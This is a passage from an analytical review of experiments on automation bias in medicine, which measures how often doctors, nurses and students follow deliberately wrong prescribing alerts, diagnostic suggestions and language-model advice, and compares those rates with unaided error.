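The 27 switches from right to wrong were spread fairly widely among the GPs. Fifteen of the 26 GPs made at least one, compared with about 17 expected by chance, so a few gullible doctors cannot explain the result. Four GPs said afterwards that they had found the program unreliable, yet all four had changed some prescriptions after seeing its advice, and two had switched from right to wrong.

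GPs who trusted the program more also changed their prescriptions more often. However, Goddard measured this trust at the end, so some GPs may have reported trusting the program because they had followed it. Their general trust in decision support, rated before the first case, did not predict how often they changed their prescriptions.

GPs with more years of practice made fewer changes of any kind (a correlation of −0.61, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). They also seemed to switch from right to wrong less often, but this could be due to chance (P = .07). Experience correlated weakly with more right prescriptions before the advice (0.23) and fewer afterwards (−0.19), though neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero. If the change in correlation is real, the less experienced GPs caught up because they accepted more of the program's help, as the junior readers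 apparently did in the mammography and ECG experiments.

Goddard found no significant difference between hard and medium cases in the number of times GPs switched from a right answer to a wrong one. But GPs initially got fewer of the hard cases right, so the same number of switches would mean that in hard cases they gave up a larger share of their right answers after wrong advice.

These comparisons would be more reliable with more doctors. Goddard planned to recruit 72 and put half of them under time pressure, but had to drop the time-pressure part because too few volunteered. A mailing company emailed about 3,000 GPs, of whom 23 clicked through to the website. Doctors who answer an email about decision support may like such software more than their colleagues do.

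### False and missing drug alerts

Many prescribing programs leave the choice of drug to the clinician and show an alert if it looks unsafe. These programs can fail by giving no alert for a dangerous prescription or by warning against a safe one. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested both failures with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree.

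Each student worked through nine scenarios, which gave a short patient history and a list of three or eight drugs to prescribe. Each list included one drug that was dangerous for that patient, for example because it interacted with another drug or the dose was too high. A pharmacist rated one of the nine dangerous prescriptions as potentially lethal and five as serious. The students had to prescribe all the drugs that were safe and leave out any that weren't.

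Three scenarios had no alerts, and the students knew this. In another three, the program correctly warned them about the dangerous drug. In the last three, it failed to warn them about the dangerous drug and falsely warned them about a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check them in the program's built-in drug reference.

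| Error | No alerts | Right alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous drug (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out the safe drug (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The students missed nearly half of the dangerous prescriptions when they worked without the program, so they would have missed many of the 77.8% anyway. The program's failure to alert them added 29 percentage points. About 56% of the students who would otherwise have caught the problem missed it because of this failure, close to the 54% for the British mammogram readers of 2004 whose software had failed to mark a cancer.

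Coincidence explains far less of the response to false alerts, because students seldom left out the safe drug without one. They left it out 57 percentage points more often after a false alert, one of the largest effects in any experiment on wrong computer advice to clinicians. The program's design may have contributed, since students could obey an alert simply by removing the drug but had to give a reason to override it. Leaving the drug out may also have seemed safer, although these patients needed it.

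The program's false alerts and missed warnings always occurred together, which may have made the omission errors worse. Every scenario contained exactly one dangerous drug, and a student who noticed this could reasonably have stopped looking after the first alert. When that alert was false, the student would have removed a safe drug and prescribed the dangerous one. A program that missed the dangerous drug but gave no false alert might have misled fewer students.

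Lyell and colleagues report that incorrect alerts increased the total number of prescribing errors by 86.6%, while correct alerts reduced it by 58.8%. The first figure is somewhat too high because it compares totals from unequal numbers of scenarios. The researchers excluded scenarios in which a student never triggered a planned interruption, which left 324 scenarios without alerts and 356 with incorrect alerts. Errors per scenario rose by about 70%.

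In a third of the scenarios, the program interrupted students while they were looking up a drug and asked them to calculate a dose. The interruptions made no significant difference. Students were also not significantly more likely to follow wrong alerts with lists of eight drugs than with lists of three. But the interrupted students could still see their half-finished order on screen when they returned, and nobody was hurrying them, so the result might have been different on a hospital ward.

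If missing a dangerous drug and withholding a safe one are equally bad, the alerts in this experiment would do more good than harm as long as they failed in fewer than about one scenario in three. That figure doesn't carry over to a real prescribing program. Most real prescriptions contain no dangerous drug, so correct alerts have fewer chances to help and false ones more chances to harm. But practising clinicians often override alerts. The students had little experience of prescribing, and only seven of the 120 had any training in such programs. They had not yet learned to ignore warnings and would probably obey fewer after a year on the wards.

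### How often the students checked

The program recorded which pages of the drug reference each student opened. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, used these records to check whether students had looked up the relevant drug. They left out the interrupted scenarios.

| Situation | Opened the drug's page | Error rate if opened | Error rate if not opened |
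|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous drug, alerts switched off | 47% | 35% | 57% |
| Dangerous drug, program failed to warn | 15% | 46% | 83% |
| Safe drug, false alert | 49% | 46% | 83% |

Nearly half of the students looked up the dangerous drug when the alerts were switched off, but fewer than one in six did when the alerts were on and gave no warning about it. Students who didn't look it up made more errors, and Lyell and colleagues think the lack of checking very likely caused them.

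However, the drop in checking can't have caused most of the increase in omission errors on its own. If students had opened the page as rarely as they did with wrong alerts, but the error rates for those who opened it and those who didn't had been the same as without alerts, the overall rate of omission errors would have risen from 47% to 54%. It actually rose to 77%. On this rough estimate, the drop in checking accounts for only about seven of the 30 points, and the rest comes from higher error rates in both groups.

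The estimate may be too low, because the students who stopped checking may have been the ones who most needed the reference. Still, something else must have changed, because without alerts, 43% of the students who never opened the page avoided the error, compared with only 17% when a program was running and gave no warning. The 43% presumably knew the drug was dangerous or worked it out from the history. With a program running, students seem to have also thought less carefully about what they already knew. This fits an earlier analysis of the same experiment, which found that students who missed a dangerous drug had experienced a lower mental workload than those who caught it.

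Of the students who looked up a safe drug after a false alert, 46% still did not prescribe it, even though the page they opened contradicted the alert. Lyell and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing", a term from research on pilots and industrial operators. Some students may have only glanced at the page. Those who left out the safe drug after a false alert spent 24% of their time in the reference, compared with 30% for those who prescribed it. Others may have read the page properly and decided to follow the alert even though they couldn't find the reason for it.

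Telling students to check had only a limited effect. All of them had been told to, and the alert linked to the relevant page, but about half of the students who saw a false alert did not look the drug up. Eleven students never opened the reference in any of the scenarios analysed.

### When to switch from a drip to tablets

Hospital doctors often start antibiotics through a drip and must then decide when the patient is well enough for tablets. Switching sooner can shorten the hospital stay and reduce infections from the drip, but doctors often wait too long. According to *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology*, 19% of patients in England stay on a drip even though they meet the criteria for switching.

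*The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (2025) tested AI advice on prescribing antimicrobials with 42 clinicians from 23 British hospitals. Most were senior doctors, and a third specialized in infectious diseases. They judged 12 written cases, some with an AI recommendation added to the usual information. The AI was wrong in several cases.

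The researchers conclude that clinicians could identify and ignore the incorrect advice. In many of the cases, decisions were much the same with and without the AI. Two factors may explain why this result is more encouraging than those of the two earlier experiments. These clinicians made such decisions regularly, and they could compare the AI's recommendation with official guidance on switching and advice from a second program that followed guidelines, both shown next to it. The medical students also had a drug reference, but they had to open it themselves.

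However, the experiment was too small to show that wrong advice had little effect. If the two groups were about equal, roughly 21 clinicians saw each case with the AI and 21 without. If 10 of 21 chose wrongly without the AI and 16 of 21 did so after wrong advice, that rise of 29 percentage points would still fall just short of statistical significance (P = .06). A shift as large as the one among Goddard's GPs, at most 17 points, could easily have gone undetected in any single case.

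Where the advice made a significant difference, it made clinicians less likely to switch to tablets (odds ratio 0.13, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.50). In the clearest example, the patient's real doctors had also chosen to continue the drip, so this is not evidence that the AI misled anyone. It does suggest that the most persuasive errors would be wrong recommendations to stay on the drip, because they would encourage a habit doctors already have. Many doctors would have made the same choice unaided. These errors would also be hard to notice afterwards, because a patient who stays on a drip for an extra day or two usually recovers anyway.

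CAMO-Net's *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing* (2025), the research group's own account, describes the study as offering "rare, real-world insight". The AI was built for real use, but the clinicians judged cases on a website, where they could not examine a patient or consult a colleague. The researchers call for further studies in clinical practice to establish whether the system is safe and useful.

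The study also tested an idea that GPs had proposed more than a decade earlier, that such programs should give reasons for their advice. This was their most common answer when Goddard asked what mattered most in the programs' design. The antibiotic system gave its reasons on optional pages, but clinicians opened these only 9% of the time, so the explanations could rarely help them notice a wrong recommendation.

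## Wrong diagnoses suggested in written and simulated cases

Clinicians diagnosing a whole patient can check a suggestion against the history, examination and test results, so a wrong one should be easier to catch. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave hospital clinicians in 13 US states nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways) was to be the cause.

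HealthDay (2023) reports that two of the cases came without AI and set the baseline. Six others came with predictions, some from a standard AI model and some from one that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of the clinicians also saw explanations of the predictions and 231 did not. The explanations were heatmaps on the chest X-ray.

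| What clinicians saw | Approximate accuracy | Change from no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73% | |
| Standard model | 76% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | 77% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 62% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | 64% | −9.1 points |

A heatmap that highlighted an irrelevant part of the X-ray made a 2-point difference, which could be due to chance, even though it should have revealed that the model was biased.

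Clinicians working alone were right in 73% of their judgments. When neither model gave explanations, the standard model raised their accuracy by about 3 points and the biased model lowered it by 11.3, a gap of 14 points between the two. The 11.3-point drop equals about 15% of the judgments clinicians would have got right alone. These figures count judgments about each possible cause, not whole patients, so they don't show how many patients would have received a wrong diagnosis.

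### Physicians trained to check the AI

Language models can also generate fluent arguments for a diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on these models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult their usual references and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

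The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to a group whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of the six cases. The other 22, the control group, saw the model's unaltered recommendations. Both groups received recommendations, so the trial compares flawed advice with ordinary advice.

The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), describes the scoring. For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses and earned one point for each plausible one. They also listed findings for and against each diagnosis, which earned one point if partly correct and two if completely correct. They then named a leading diagnosis and up to three next steps, each worth one or two points. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from, and the researchers converted the total to a percentage.

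The control group averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. The difference was probably larger for the leading diagnosis because a physician who put the model's wrong diagnosis first and the right one second could still get most of the marks in the full score.

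These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the errors affected only those three, and the control group did equally well on both halves, the unadjusted gap on the leading diagnosis would have been about 29 points on the cases with errors. Physicians would have scored roughly 62% on them, compared with 90% in the control group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

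The trial had no unaided group, so it can't show how much of the 29 points came from harm and how much from losing the model's help. In the respiratory-failure experiment, lost help accounted for only a fifth of the gap, but a model that can discuss a whole case may help more than one that reads an X-ray. Cusacovich and colleagues cite an earlier trial by the same Pakistani group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, among the evidence that trained doctors gain more from these models than untrained ones do. If so, lost help would account for a larger part of the 29 points.

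Qazi and colleagues conclude that even AI-trained physicians are vulnerable to automation bias. Their results support this, although part of the effect may come from losing correct AI advice rather than from following wrong advice. The results don't show that the training failed, because every participant had taken the course and untrained physicians might have done worse.

### What doctors would have said without the suggestion

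The simulated consultations that Cusacovich and colleagues ran in Spain did include an unaided comparison, in which physicians could not see the AI assistant's suggestions. The patient's voice and answers came from a language model. The assistant, a separate program, listened to the conversation and displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses with brief reasons, along with suggested questions and examinations.

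The researchers had picked difficult cases, and the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. They report how often the physician's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion. The other rows of the table are calculated from their totals. For example, physicians working alone put the right diagnosis first in 61 consultations. The assistant's leading suggestion, which was hidden from them, was also right in 47 of these and wrong in the other 14.

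| Physician's first diagnosis when the assistant was wrong | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |
| Same as the assistant's | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |
| Wrong in another way | 14 of 47 (30%) | 16 of 51 (31%) |

The increase in agreement came almost entirely from consultations that would otherwise have ended with the right diagnosis ranked first. This is unlike the ECG experiment by Tsai and colleagues, in which agreement doubled while accuracy barely fell. But the numbers are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted 17-point excess runs from −2.7 to 36.8.

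Physicians who had not seen the assistant's wrong suggestion still made the same diagnosis in 40% of consultations, partly because the suggestion was based only on what was said in the consultation. A physician who suspected the wrong disease and asked mainly about it would have led the assistant to the same mistake. This would also happen in real consultations, where the matching suggestion might then reassure the physician.

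Right suggestions influenced physicians more than wrong ones. When the assistant was right, the physician's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 64% of consultations if the suggestion was hidden and 82% if it was visible. Seeing the suggestion therefore led about half of the physicians who would otherwise have disagreed with a right suggestion to adopt it, compared with a little over a quarter of those who would have disagreed with a wrong one. Overall, physicians included the right diagnosis among their three diagnoses in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 65% without it.

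On the easiest quarter of the cases, however, the physicians did about 8 points worse with the assistant. The researchers ranked difficulty by how well physicians did alone. The easiest cases were therefore partly those on which the unaided physicians had been lucky, so some decline was to be expected.

One of the three authors works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant and supplied it for the experiment. This is a reason for caution, particularly about the reported benefit. However, the researchers published the data from all 260 consultations, and the physicians who judged the diagnoses did not know which ones came from assisted consultations.

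Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, also had some clinicians judge cases without the software, but their sample was far smaller. Twenty-one American clinicians and trainees each read the records of four children and decided whether to refer them for an autism evaluation. For two of the four, software underlined sentences describing behaviour that matched the official criteria for autism, counted the matches and suggested a decision. Leroy and colleagues developed the software and offer it on a public website, so they too had a stake in the result, though not clearly a commercial one.

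Clinicians decided correctly 62.5% of the time when the software was right and 40.0% of the time (four of ten decisions) when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without the software, they were right 66.7% of the time. Correct suggestions are unlikely to have made their decisions worse, so the difference between 62.5% and 66.7% mostly reflects how widely results vary in a sample of this size.

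The software was wrong about only two of the eight children. Leroy and colleagues also report how clinicians diagnosed one of them, River, without the software. Three of the six clinicians who worked alone were right, compared with two of the six who saw the wrong suggestion. The researchers had accidentally left a sentence in River's record stating that the child had autism, but more than half of the twelve clinicians still decided otherwise.

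Leroy and colleagues emphasize that after a wrong suggestion, trainees were right in none of their four decisions, while fully trained clinicians were right in four of six (67%). This difference fits the evidence from mammograms and brain scans that inexperienced readers follow wrong advice more, but so few decisions add little to that evidence. The fully trained clinicians also did better with wrong suggestions than with right ones (67% against 56%), which is hard to explain except by chance.

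### Low trust and repeated corrections

In a pilot by Choudhury and colleagues, participants did not reliably reject recommendations they had little trust in. The 59 nurses and nine physicians each read 21 short cases with a diagnosis and recommendation written by a language model. In 11 of the cases, this advice was deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected the advice in each case and rated how much they trusted it, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it. They never gave their own diagnosis, so their judgments with and without the advice can't be compared.

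Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and 568 of 680 right ones (84%). The 748 include 24 cases in which the participant ran out of time, which the researchers counted as rejections. Without these, the acceptance rate for wrong recommendations is 52%.

Participants rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than right ones on a seven-point scale. These averages don't establish that people accepted advice they distrusted. Participants rejected half of the wrong recommendations, and low ratings in those cases could account for the whole difference, even if those who accepted wrong recommendations trusted them as much as any other. Participants also gave their ratings after their decisions, on the same screen, so some may have chosen a rating to match what they had decided.

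Participants showed no sign of learning to spot the AI's errors, even though it was wrong more often than it was right. After each case, they found out whether the recommendation had been right, and they won or lost ten points accordingly. The first four recommendations were right and the fifth was wrong, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted the fifth. The participants accepted 51% of the ten wrong recommendations that followed, though those were different cases and may have been harder to judge.

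The participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody checked their credentials. Nurses also don't usually make these diagnoses at work. The 50% figure is therefore weak evidence about physicians, who might recognize more of the errors.

Qualified doctors also struggled to learn from feedback in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026). In this experiment, 105 physicians decided whether to give a new drug to 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive, but the labels had no bearing on recovery. In both groups, 70% recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw the outcome after every decision, yet they still gave the drug less often to patients labelled as barely sensitive.

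Decisions like these can make a false label look true. Suppose a physician treats 80% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 50% of the others. Then 60% of the first group and 45% of the second will recover, which seems to confirm the label unless the physician compares only the patients who took the drug. Physicians in the experiment had only the label and the outcomes to guide them, so they probably relied on the label more than they would in practice. But doctors in practice often have less chance to learn from mistakes, because they may see a patient's outcome weeks later or not at all.

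### Reasons and citations

The form of a language model's answer seems to affect how often doctors follow a wrong diagnosis. In the radiology trial *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians followed wrong diagnoses 25% to 31% of the time when the model gave only its answer, and 63% to 80% when it listed possible diagnoses. A list contains more wrong diagnoses to agree with, which may account for part of the gap. Even so, the result is evidence against the Brno ECG researchers' advice to print several diagnoses.

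The timing of the explanation may also matter. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which physicians deferred more to a language model when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, especially if they also saw its explanation first. Physicians who have not yet reached a diagnosis may adopt the model's reasoning, whereas those who have can use the explanation to check theirs.

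Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested explanations that a doctor can verify. They built an assistant that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and shows the passages it relied on. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, mostly about diagnosis and treatment, first without the assistant. The physicians then saw the assistant's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

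Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts also allow a separate calculation for right and wrong advice.

| Assistant's answer | Decisions | Physicians wrong before | Physicians wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 171 (27%) | 67 (10%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 44 (48%) | 61 (66%) |

Physicians had been right on their own in 48 of the cases where the assistant was wrong, and they abandoned their answer in 17 of them (35%). These switches are 2.3% of all 736 decisions. Few of them were changes of mind unrelated to the advice, because physicians abandoned only six of the 473 right answers that the assistant agreed with. The 35% is close to the rates for the Milan mammogram readers and Goddard's GPs.

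Most of the switches happened when the physician thought a source backed the wrong answer. Physicians gave up their right answer in 15 of 23 cases (65%) when they saw support in at least one source, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) when they saw none. Chanda and colleagues argue that a passage about the right disease or drug can make an answer look proven without establishing it.

The figures are consistent with that, but the researchers did not control which sources looked convincing. Physicians judged the sources after seeing the assistant's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because they were already inclined to change their minds. An experiment could separate the two explanations by randomly attaching strong, weak or no sources to the same wrong answers.

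The physicians' judgment of the sources was still useful overall. When they were wrong and the assistant was right, they accepted the correction in 77% of cases if they saw support for it in the sources and 34% if they did not. Sources also supported right answers more often than wrong ones. Had the physicians ignored the sources, they would therefore have kept some right answers but missed many more corrections.

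Physicians probably read the sources more carefully in the experiment than they would at work, because they had to rate every one. The experiment also highlighted the relevant sentences and hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook. At work, a busy doctor might see a respected guideline's name and accept the answer without reading the passage.

The assistant ran on Llama-4 Scout, which a hospital can run on its own computers but which is weaker than the leading models. On the larger set of test questions from which the experiment drew, the assistant was wrong about 13% of the time, compared with 7% when the researchers used GPT-5 in the same system. A stronger model such as GPT-5 would give physicians about half as many wrong answers, but it might also find more convincing passages to support those that remained. The experiment did not test whether physicians would catch those errors.

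## How the rates compare with unaided error

Sixteen experiments recorded what clinicians did with wrong advice and with no advice, on the same or comparable cases. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians classified throat disease before anyone had looked at the larynx, first unaided and then with the results of software that analyses sound. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians made diagnoses alone, with an AI's predictions, and with a version of the AI that withheld its least certain predictions.

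The last column of the table divides the rise by the largest rise possible, which is the share of answers that did not already contain the mistake. In rows that count any wrong answer, the column gives the net share of right answers lost.

| Study | What counted | Without advice | With wrong advice | Points | Ratio | Share moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, chest X-rays | CT scan after a false alarm | 51.4% | 86.0% | +34.6 | 1.7 | 71% |
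| Lyell and colleagues, prescribing | Safe drug left out after a false alert | 7.4% | 64.3% | +56.9 | 8.7 | 61% |
| Kim, brain scans (residents) | Follow-up scan after a false mark | 33.3% | 73.3% | +40.0 | 2.2 | 60% |
| Hillson, ECGs | Error matching the computer's | 70.2% | 87.3% | +17.1 | 1.2 | 57% |
| Lyell and colleagues, prescribing | Dangerous drug prescribed, no alert | 49.1% | 77.8% | +28.7 | 1.6 | 56% |
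| Alberdi, mammograms | Cancer missed, no mark | 54% | 79% | +25 | 1.5 | 54% |
| Tsai, ECGs | Agreement with the wrong reading | 34.6% | 67.7% | +33.1 | 2.0 | 51% |
| Taib and colleagues, mammograms | Cancer missed, no mark | 29% | 61% | +32 | 2.1 | 45% |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology questions | Any wrong answer | 47.8% | 66.3% | +18.5 | 1.4 | 35% |
| Bernstein, chest X-rays | Cancer missed, AI result "normal" | 2.7% | 33.0% | +30.3 | 12.2 | 31% |
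| *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease* | Same wrong category | 28.4% | 50.0% | +21.6 | 1.8 | 30% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues, consultations | Same wrong first diagnosis | 40.4% | 56.9% | +16.4 | 1.4 | 28% |
| *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease* | Any wrong answer | 61.4% | 70.1% | +8.7 | 1.1 | 23% |
| Southern and Arnsten, one ECG | Revascularization recommended | 10.2% | 30.4% | +20.2 | 3.0 | 22% |
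| *Selective Prediction* | Any wrong answer | 37% | 47% | +10 | 1.3 | 16% |
| Novotny, ECGs | Any wrong answer | about 50% | about 58% | +8 | 1.2 | 16% |
| Jabbour, respiratory failure | Any wrong judgment | 27% | 38% | +11.3 | 1.4 | 15% |
| Tsai, ECGs | Any wrong answer | 43.3% | 51.7% | +8.4 | 1.2 | 15% |
| Küper, skin lesions | Any wrong answer | 49.0% | 56.1% | +7.1 | 1.1 | 14% |
| Rainey and colleagues, fractures | Any wrong answer | 37.7% | 42.5% | +4.8 | 1.1 | 8% |
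| Taib and colleagues, mammograms | Healthy woman recalled after a false alarm | 79% | 61% | −18 | 0.8 | None |

### Three calculations

Tsai's residents agreed with the wrong reading 34.6% of the time when unaided, so their agreement could rise by at most 65.4 points. It rose by 33.1 points, or 51% of that maximum. Their total error rose from 43.3% to 51.7%, a net loss of 15% of their unaided accuracy (8.4 of 56.7 points).

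In the larynx experiment, agreement with the software's wrong answers rose much more than error did, because most of the answers clinicians changed to match the software were already wrong. The software was wrong in 264 assessments, and in 75 of these the clinician had already chosen the same wrong category unaided. In the other 189, clinicians switched to the software's category 57 times, replacing a right answer in 24 cases and a different wrong answer in 33. If clinicians kept their answer in all 75 cases of coincidental agreement, as the table assumes, agreement rose by 57 assessments, while the number of right answers fell by only about 23. Clinicians also gave up wrong answers more often (33 of 87, or 38%) than right ones (24 of 102, or 24%).

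For the cancers that the mammography software missed, the calculation is (61 − 29) / (100 − 29), or 45%. Both percentages are medians across ten readers, so the 32-point difference between them is not necessarily the average loss.

In the experiment by Southern and Arnsten, 5 of 49 residents (10.2%) recommended revascularization without the false printout, and 17 of 56 (30.4%) did so with it. The rate tripled, but the printout swayed only about 22% of the residents who would not otherwise have recommended revascularization (20.2 / 89.8).

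The printout may also have had a modest effect on the diagnosis. Counts in Goddard's thesis suggest that 28 of the 56 residents with the printout read the ECG as ischemia, compared with 20 of the 49 without it. This difference of nine percentage points could be due to chance in groups this small.

Trainees in breast imaging showed a similar split between diagnosis and treatment. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, when trainees saw a wrong risk estimate but still chose the right BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's management to fit the estimate 19.4% of the time. They chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. Most rows of the table count diagnoses, so they may understate how often wrong advice changes treatment.

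The ratio column is the easiest to misread because a ratio depends heavily on the starting error rate. Wrong AI results made radiologists miss 12 times as many cancers on chest X-rays, while doctors in Hillson's ECG experiment made 1.2 times as many errors with a wrong printout. But 70% of those doctors' answers were wrong without a printout, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.4. The wrong printout turned 57% of the otherwise correct answers into errors, compared with 31% for the wrong AI results on chest X-rays.

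### Studies that lack the comparison

Other well-known rates have no unaided figure for the same cases, or only a doubtful one.

| Study | Result with wrong advice | Nearest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch, mammograms | 55% to 80% wrong, depending on experience | 18% to 20% wrong with right advice |
| Rezazade Mehrizi, mammograms | 72% wrong | 39% wrong when radiologists chose not to look at the advice |
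| Gaube, chest X-rays | Radiologists agreed in 50% of cases, other doctors in 62% | About 40 points fewer errors with right advice |
| Morisset, fetal ultrasound | Physicians accepted 70% of misses and 76% of false alarms | 46% and 19% error on all images |
| Kücking, wounds | 39% agreement | 21% error among a different sample, on different images |
| Qazi and colleagues, written cases | Roughly 38% wrong leading diagnosis | 10% with unaltered advice |
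| Choudhury and colleagues, written cases | 50% acceptance | 84% acceptance of right advice |
| Lindow and colleagues, ECGs in practice | At least 40% uncorrected (36 of 89) | None |
| Bogun, ECGs in hospital | 24% uncorrected | None |

Several of these rates are higher than most in the first table, but that doesn't mean the advice did more harm. A 50% agreement rate could result almost entirely from the advice, as with the false drug alerts, or mostly from coincidence, as in the Spanish consultations.

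### Pooled estimates

The overall figure usually comes from a systematic review of automation bias that Goddard and colleagues published in 2011. Goddard's thesis includes the same review with its underlying counts. The researchers found 74 relevant studies, 30 of them in healthcare, but judged only four similar enough to combine. In those four, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (risk ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

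The combined counts are 231 wrong decisions out of 427 (54%) with the computer and 172 out of 407 (42%) without it. The "26%" therefore corresponds to a rise of about 12 percentage points from a high starting rate. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of clinicians whom wrong advice misleads.

The four studies measured slightly different things. For Tsai's experiment, Goddard used total errors (93 of 180 against 78 of 180), giving a ratio of 1.19. Using agreement with the computer's wrong reading instead would have given 1.96. For the experiment by Southern and Arnsten, Goddard's totals are exactly twice the number of residents, apparently because Goddard counted each resident's reading and recommendation separately. In the fourth study, by Sowan, nurses checked infusions for mistakes using either computer-generated or handwritten orders, so the comparison group also had orders to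 check against. The confidence interval is probably too narrow, since it treats 180 readings by 30 residents as if they came from 180 different people.

The review also found four studies that counted how often clinicians switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one. Friedman reported switches in 6% of decisions, Westbrook 7%, Berner 8% (21 of 272) and McKibbon 11%. These are percentages of all decisions, including those in which the first answer was already wrong or the computer was right. In Westbrook's study, only 29% of answers were correct beforehand, so clinicians changed about a quarter of their correct answers to incorrect ones. Goddard did not pool the four studies because they had no control group.

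Newer pooled figures are much higher. *A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Bias in Radiology* (2026), a conference poster, combined five studies and found an odds ratio of 4.89 (95% confidence interval 2.14 to 11.18). Part of the gap comes from using odds, which exaggerate a ratio when errors are common, but Goddard's totals still give an odds ratio of only about 1.6. The choice of comparison probably matters more. The poster's odds ratio of 15.57 for Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists compares their accuracy with wrong advice to their accuracy with right advice, rather than with no advice. The pooled 4.89 therefore partly reflects the lost benefit of right advice as well as the harm from wrong advice.

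*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) pooled six experiments in which more than 300 medical professionals gave their own diagnosis before seeing an AI's. When the AI disagreed, they adopted its answer 28% of the time (95% confidence interval 22% to 33%), counting right and wrong advice together. For wrong advice alone, the researchers report a score on a logarithmic scale, given as −1.83 in the text and −1.50 in the table. These values imply that clinicians gave up roughly 15% to 20% of the correct diagnoses that the AI contradicted, close to the 20% that Berger and colleagues found across ten datasets. Cabitza and colleagues were more concerned about clinicians keeping a wrong diagnosis after the AI had offered the right one.

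### Denominators and answer keys

Much of the spread in published rates comes from differences in how studies count adoption. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists saw a wrong AI prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations, and their final diagnosis matched it in 93 (78%). In 81 of those 93, they had already made the same wrong diagnosis unaided. In the other 12, they switched from a right diagnosis to the wrong one. These switches make up 10% of the cases with wrong advice, 0.2% of all observations, and at least 31% of the cases with wrong advice in which the unaided diagnosis was right. The last figure is a minimum because at most 39 of the 120 unaided diagnoses can have been right.

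Counting how many clinicians improved or worsened overall makes the harm even harder to see. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians abandoned 35% of the correct answers that the assistant contradicted, but 37 of the 46 finished with a higher score, eight with the same score and one with a lower score.

The measured rate also depends on which answers are counted as correct. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports how often participants reading knee X-rays accepted a wrong AI answer. The rate was 15.6% over 50 images with their original labels, 11.4% on the 27 unambiguous images, and 7.8% when independent radiologists supplied the correct answers for those 27. Apparent over-reliance fell by half without any change in the participants' answers.

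Every row in the last column of the main table uses the same formula, so different denominators can't explain the differences between rows. The outcome the researchers counted still matters, since most of the rows that count any wrong answer are near the bottom. Tsai's experiment appears at both 51% and 15%.

### Hard cases and believable errors

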